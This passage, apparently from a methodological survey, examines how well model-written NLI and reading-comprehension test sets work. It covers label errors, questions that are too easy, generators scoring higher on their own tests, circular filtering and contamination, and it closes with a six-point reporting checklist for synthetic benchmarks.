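That holds for a given observed gap, but label noise also makes the gap smaller. If two models are right on 96% and 92% of pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated to the labeling errors, about 270 pairs are enough to reach a z-score of 1.96 with perfect labels. With 10% wrong labels, the models score 86.6% and 83.2%, and reaching 1.96 takes about 850 pairs. A test that compares the models pair by pair would need fewer in both cases, but noise would still raise the number.

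Errors concentrated in one label distort the scores for that label. Nearly all the GPT-4 pairs that Proebsting and Poliak rejected were entailments, so a flawless model tested on their sample would seem to have trouble with entailment.

Wrong labels can also make a test set look harder than it is. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write multiple-choice mathematics questions and measured how often a group of models failed the hardest fifth. The error rate fell from 62.8% to 51.5% after two procedures for correcting the answers. The researchers suspect that wrong answers in the key partly explain the higher figure.

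### Valid questions that are too easy

Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite two reading-comprehension datasets, CondaQA and DROP, and found that a test with correct answers can still be a poor one. In reading comprehension, unlike NLI, a model answers questions about a passage, but both tasks depend on what a text implies. CondaQA's questions are about what follows from a negated statement, and DROP's require counting, comparison or arithmetic.

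Both datasets include small edits that can change the answer. One CondaQA passage says that a fire destroyed nearly everything a man owned except a guitar and a car. An edited version lists the guitar among the losses, and the question is whether he could play it after the fire. A model has to answer correctly for every version in a group, called a bundle, to get credit for consistency.

The instructions written for crowd workers worked poorly as prompts, so Gill and colleagues replaced them with prompts that took GPT-4 Turbo through the task in steps. The model wrote eight questions per passage, and the researchers kept the first that passed a series of filters, which were further model calls. One of the researchers then judged 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of 100 DROP questions valid.

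Sixteen language-processing researchers next compared model-written and human-written items side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better met the dataset's specification. The model's items won more often than they lost in five of six comparisons, but the margins were small and many pairs were ties. For CondaQA questions, the model's items won 11, lost 10 and tied 10. The exception was DROP's edits, where the human-written items won 11 to 6. Gill and colleagues think the model's items did well because they are simpler and follow the guidelines more closely, while people interpret the guidelines loosely and add touches of their own.

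They then tested five models on both versions, using only valid items on which at least two of three crowd workers gave the same answer. Each cell gives the score on the human-written version, then the score on the model-written one. The DROP score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Model | CondaQA, single questions | CondaQA, whole bundles | DROP, single questions |
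|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the generator) | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 |

The model-written questions were easier for every model, though only slightly for Llama 3.3 on CondaQA. Llama 3.3 was also the clear exception on bundles, where its score fell by almost 15 points and it dropped from first place to last. On single CondaQA questions, GPT-4o rose from last place to first. On DROP, the five models kept the same order, although their scores rose by 17 to 24 points.

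The model-written CondaQA has only 59 questions and 44 complete bundles, so the margin of error on Llama's fall is about 20 points, and the fall could be due to chance. GPT-4o's rise is less likely to be due to chance.

The DROP result has a different weakness. GPT-4o's score of 61.7 comes from the subset of questions for which people had also written edits, and Gill and colleagues could not fully explain why that subset was so hard. On 1,000 ordinary questions from DROP's test set, GPT-4o scored 83.1, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. The generated questions are easier than the subset but perhaps no easier than DROP as a whole.

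The CondaQA questions written by people were also longer, averaging 27 words against 18 for the generated ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that models follow regular patterns and lack the variety that makes human questions hard. They recommend generated data for large, cheap checks of specific skills, and human-written data for testing how models handle complex cases. GPT-4's contradictions about swimming are a similar case in NLI, because they are correct but easy to guess.

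### Do models score higher on their own data?

A model might also have an advantage on a test it wrote. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, had six models each write test data for six datasets, then ran every model on every test. The tasks were recognizing what a user wants, finding names in text and rating how similar two sentences are.

Some tests were easier than others, so Maheshwari and colleagues subtract the average score of all six models on a test from each model's score. A model's "bias factor" is this difference on the test it wrote minus its average difference on the tests that other models wrote. For example, a model that beats the average by 8 points on its own test and by an average of 5 points on the other models' tests has a bias factor of 0.03.

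| Model | Average bias factor over six datasets |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.019 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.016 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.038 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | +0.016 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +0.061 |

The paper prints −0.095 for Llama 3 70B, which is the sum of its six figures, while the table gives the average. The advantage models have on their own data is small and irregular in this experiment. Only the two Mixtral models fit Maheshwari and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models do better on their own data and larger ones don't. The larger GPT model had a greater advantage than the smaller one, and both Llama models did slightly worse on their own data. More than half of the small Mixtral's advantage comes from one dataset of tweets.

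Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, found a larger and steadier advantage for models on tests they had written themselves. Seven models wrote multiple-choice questions in mathematics and general knowledge, and the researchers compared each model's scores on its own tests with its scores on established human-written ones. To allow for difficulty, they divided each score by the average score of a group of reference models. This ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own test than on the human-written one in mathematics, and 0.058 higher in general knowledge. If the reference models average 60%, an advantage of 0.103 is about 6 percentage points.

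They also measured where the advantage comes from, changing one part of the test at a time.

| What came from the tested model | What stayed independent of it | Advantage in mathematics | Advantage in general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording, by paraphrasing human questions | Questions and answers | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The questions, reworded by o3-mini | Answers, given by o3-mini in place of people | 0.025 | 0.008 |
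| The answers to human-written questions | Questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Most of the advantage comes from the answer key. A model that gets a question wrong when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, so the mistake counts as correct. This tendency corresponds to a high *r* in the formula for scores.

When a model writes NLI pairs to order, the instruction sets each label, so the model can write a pair that doesn't fit its label and still recognize the true relation later. GPT-4 did this with many of its neutral pairs in *Math Natural Language Inference*. The researchers nevertheless treated GPT-4's intended labels as correct when they scored nine models. GPT-4 matched 75 of the 89 labels and Claude 3 matched 74. Only 74 of the labels had the agreement of at least one mathematician, so GPT-4 must have earned credit for at least one label that none of them accepted.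 The one-pair gap between the two models is too small to show an advantage, but it does show how scores near the top of such a test can depend on labeling mistakes.

*FinNLI* (2025), an NLI dataset on financial text, comes closest to a direct test for NLI. GPT-4 wrote 2,057 of its test pairs and a Llama model wrote 1,247. The table gives the macro-F1 (%) of the best model of each of three types.

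| Model | Pairs written by GPT-4 | Pairs written by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on MultiNLI only | 65.19 | 80.43 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the financial data | 77.48 | 71.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.28 | 78.84 |

The three models rank in the opposite order on GPT-4's pairs and Llama's pairs. BART is last by 12 points on GPT-4's and first on Llama's, so someone using this test to choose a model would pick a different one depending on which half they saw.

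The figures don't support the paper's suggestion that Llama 3.1 may have scored slightly higher on the Llama-written pairs because of a preference for its own output. Llama 3.1 gained only 1.6 points on those pairs, while the other two models gained an average of nearly 5, which gives Llama 3.1 a bias factor of about −0.02. Three models are too few to settle the matter, and the two halves may differ in their source texts or mix of labels. For NLI, the choice of generator clearly changes rankings, but an advantage for the generator's own family remains unproven.

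The advantage may be greater in languages that models write badly. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation. The languages included Bemba and Aymara, which have little online text. Each model then translated the texts and judged the translations. On average across translations into English from four such languages, each model ranked its own translations first.

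A smaller advantage remained when an independent metric replaced the judge, so some of the advantage came from the texts themselves. In Aymara and Bemba, each model repeated its own narrow set of phrases, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts looped badly enough to count as degenerate. Xu and colleagues also found that strong models ranked three much weaker open models with little bias. The advantage in translation mostly disappeared when the models wrote in English, so NLI tests in Khmer or Farsi need this check more than English ones do.

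The problem extends beyond question answering and translation to search engines. Rahmani and Craswell (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, found bias in test results when language models had written the queries, judged which documents were relevant, or both.

A builder can check for such an advantage by having another model rewrite part of the test. Qwen-Plus wrote all the questions in *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge, and Qwen models were among those tested. The builders took 100 of the source texts at random, had Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 new questions from the same template, and compared every model's accuracy on the two versions, with a confidence interval for each difference. Both versions use the same source texts, so a difference between them has fewer possible causes than in *FinNLI*.

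### Evidence that generated tests can work

The best evidence for model-written NLI items comes from people's answers. Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *Generating Better Items for Cognitive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, used psychometrics, the study of how well tests measure people. They started with expert-written NLI items that people had answered in an earlier study. The items covered quantifiers ("several" and "all"), negation inside words, sentence structure and word meaning.

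An item discriminates well if people who get it right also do well on the rest of the test. For each category, Laverghetta and Licato put the three best-discriminating and three worst-discriminating items in a prompt, marked them as such, and asked GPT-3 to write more items like the best ones. They generated 400 items. Four doctoral students checked the labels, clarity and relevance, and 92 passed. Laverghetta and Licato gave 60 of these to crowd workers along with the expert-written items.

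GPT-3's items were closer to the ideal difficulty, which is about 70% correct for a three-way choice. They also discriminated better in every category except word meaning. Reliability was similar or better in all four. The measure was coefficient alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − (sum of the items' variances) / (variance of the total scores))

where *k* is the number of items. If people's answers to different items are unrelated, the total varies only as much as the items do separately, and alpha is zero. If the same people do well on item after item, the totals spread out and alpha approaches 1.

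This result is encouraging, but it comes from 18 participants. The review had also removed more than three quarters of GPT-3's items, while the expert-written set still contained items with negative discrimination, which a test designer would normally discard. Participants answered the GPT-3 items first, so tiredness may have made their answers to the expert-written items less consistent. Laverghetta and Licato also warn that similar wording can inflate reliability and that few of the surviving items were neutral. A short trial with GPT-4 gave mixed results. The study shows that a model can supply good NLI items for people to choose from, but items that separate careful people from careless ones may not separate strong models from weaker ones.

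Two studies of question answering compared how models rank on generated and human-written tests. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini only a description of the skill to test. With simple prompting, 12 models' scores on the generated mathematics test had a correlation of 0.69 with their scores on the human-written one. After the researchers added answer checks, varied the topics and made the questions gradually harder, the correlation was 0.94 for mathematics and 0.97 for general knowledge. Each question cost half a cent. People who read 80 of the questions found three with wrong answers and three with no correct option, an error rate of 7.5%. An LLM judge flagged five questions, but only three of them were among those six.

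In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) tested 13 generators by having them write questions about passages from 12 datasets that already had human-written questions. Multiple-choice questions pooled from several generators gave a similar ranking of models to the human-written questions, with a rank correlation of 0.91. For open-ended questions, the correlation was only 0.61.

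The rank correlation on multiple-choice questions depended heavily on the generator, from 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.25 for the smallest Llama. GPT-4.1 mini, a capable model, wrote questions so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Its questions were very long, and Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail helped models find the answer. In a separate test built from textbooks, people found that 9 of 120 question-and-answer pairs were wrong, again 7.5%. Majurski and Matuszek say their method isn't yet suitable for judging the most capable models.

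High rank correlations are easier to reach when the tested models differ widely in strength. If a generated test ranks 12 models exactly as a human-written one does, except that the best and third-best are swapped, the rank correlation is still 0.97. Someone deciding between small and large models can rely on such a test, but someone choosing among the top three would get the wrong answer. Differences in the spread of model strength probably explain part of the conflict with Gill and colleagues, who tested five models of fairly similar strength and found the CondaQA order scrambled.

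### When one family writes, checks and takes the test

Dataset builders often use one company's models to write the sentence pairs and check them, then later evaluate models from the same company on those pairs. Having a related model check the pairs makes the labels more accurate but the test less fair.

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 pairs and 1,000 have wrong labels. A judge model from the same family checks the labels, and the builder keeps only the pairs it confirms. The judge confirms 95% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones, so 8,550 correctly labelled pairs and 300 wrongly labelled ones remain. The share of wrong labels falls from 10% to 3.4%.

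After filtering, the judge agrees with every remaining label, so it scores 100% if it takes the test and answers as it did before. A model from another family that is right on 95% of all pairs, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, scores about 92%. Before filtering, that model was the better of the two. The filter removed correctly labelled pairs that the judge gets wrong and kept wrong labels that the judge agrees with. A model closely related to the judge would get most of the same advantage.

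The advantage to the judging model is smaller in practice, because dataset builders seldom test the model that judged the pairs and models don't always repeat their answers. Qwen, for example, gained only slightly when Keinan and Tsarfaty kept only the Hebrew pairs it had confirmed. Keeping pairs that a model gets wrong, as in *SEA-NLI*'s hard set, has the opposite effect and puts related models at a disadvantage.

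People can reduce this circularity at any of the three points, but the labels matter most. In *Silencer*, the tested model's own answers accounted for 67% of its advantage in mathematics and 80% in general knowledge. If people label the pairs without seeing the intended labels, the test no longer counts the model family's typical mistakes as correct, and only the smaller effects of wording and topic remain.

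Using several generators also reduces the advantage a model gets from having written the test. In one set of mathematics experiments in *Silencer*, improving the individual questions lowered the average advantage from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling questions from several generators then lowered it to 0.022, and giving less weight to the generators that seemed most biased lowered it to 0.014. A pool still leaves a gap between models related to one of its generators and models that are not.

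### Echoes of published datasets

SNLI and MultiNLI have been online for years, and language models have very probably trained on them. A generator could reproduce a published pair in slightly different words, and a tested model that had memorized the original could answer without doing any inference. The score on a supposedly new test would then reflect memorization.

Low word overlap, such as Proebsting and Poliak found with SNLI, doesn't rule out paraphrase. Gill and colleagues checked for paraphrases by hand, comparing 50 generated questions each from CondaQA and DROP with all the human-written questions about the same passage. None of the CondaQA questions was a paraphrase, but nine of the DROP questions were. DROP has up to 70 questions for some passages, so a new question could easily match an old one by coincidence. Whatever the cause, those nine questions test little that DROP didn't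 already test.

Someone building an NLI dataset could do the same with search software, by finding the closest published pair to each of 100 generated pairs and comparing the two. Taking premises from recent text, such as the post-September 2026 text that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used, removes most of the risk for premises, but a model could still attach a familiar hypothesis to a new premise.

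Comparisons with human-written tests are also distorted when models have seen those tests in training. In *Silencer*, some models did worse on the generated tests than on the established ones, relative to the other models, and Yuan and colleagues traced this to such contamination. A generated NLI set may therefore rank models differently from SNLI because some of them saw SNLI in training. *FinNLI* similarly warns that general NLI datasets are likely to be in models' training data. The comparison is most useful when the human-written pairs are new and unpublished.

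### What a synthetic NLI benchmark should report

None of the NLI datasets discussed so far comes with all the information a reader needs to judge it as a test set. Six details would be enough for most purposes.

1. **The generator and the prompts.** This means the exact model version, the date, the sampling settings, the full prompts with their examples, and the source and date of the premises. It should also name every model that filtered, rewrote or judged pairs, because each of these can give an advantage or a handicap to its relatives. The raw output before filtering lets others repeat the selection with a different model.

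2. **A blind label check for each label.** The builder should give the number of pairs people read, how often they agreed with the dataset, the confidence interval and the agreement between the readers. From these figures a reader can estimate the highest score that a perfect model could get. For a test set of a few thousand pairs, three people can read everything, and the builder can publish each person's label.

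3. **The hypothesis-only score.** It should come from a trained classifier and stand next to the score for guessing, with a premises-only score as well if the generator also wrote the premises.

4. **A human score.** People who had no part in setting the gold labels should take the test under the same instructions as the models. In SNLI, a single annotator's label matches the gold label 89.0% of the time. A model that scores above the human figure may be more careful than people, or it may be repeating the dataset's habits, and the score alone can't show which.

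5. **The ranking of models on this set and on a human-written one.** The comparison should include several models of similar strength, since a wide range makes agreement easy. A fresh human-written set need not be large. At the crowd rates of 2020, 500 new hypotheses with three labels each would cost about $375 to $460 before fees. A set of that size can't separate models that are a point or two apart, so the builder should give intervals for the differences and treat near-ties as ties.

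6. **Results with the generator's family left out.** The main ranking should omit relatives of any model that wrote, filtered or judged the pairs, or at least mark them. It is better still to have two unrelated generators write half of the hypotheses each, from the same kind of premises, and to publish every model's score on each half. If the order of the models changes between the halves, as it did in *FinNLI*, the benchmark can't support a ranking of those models.
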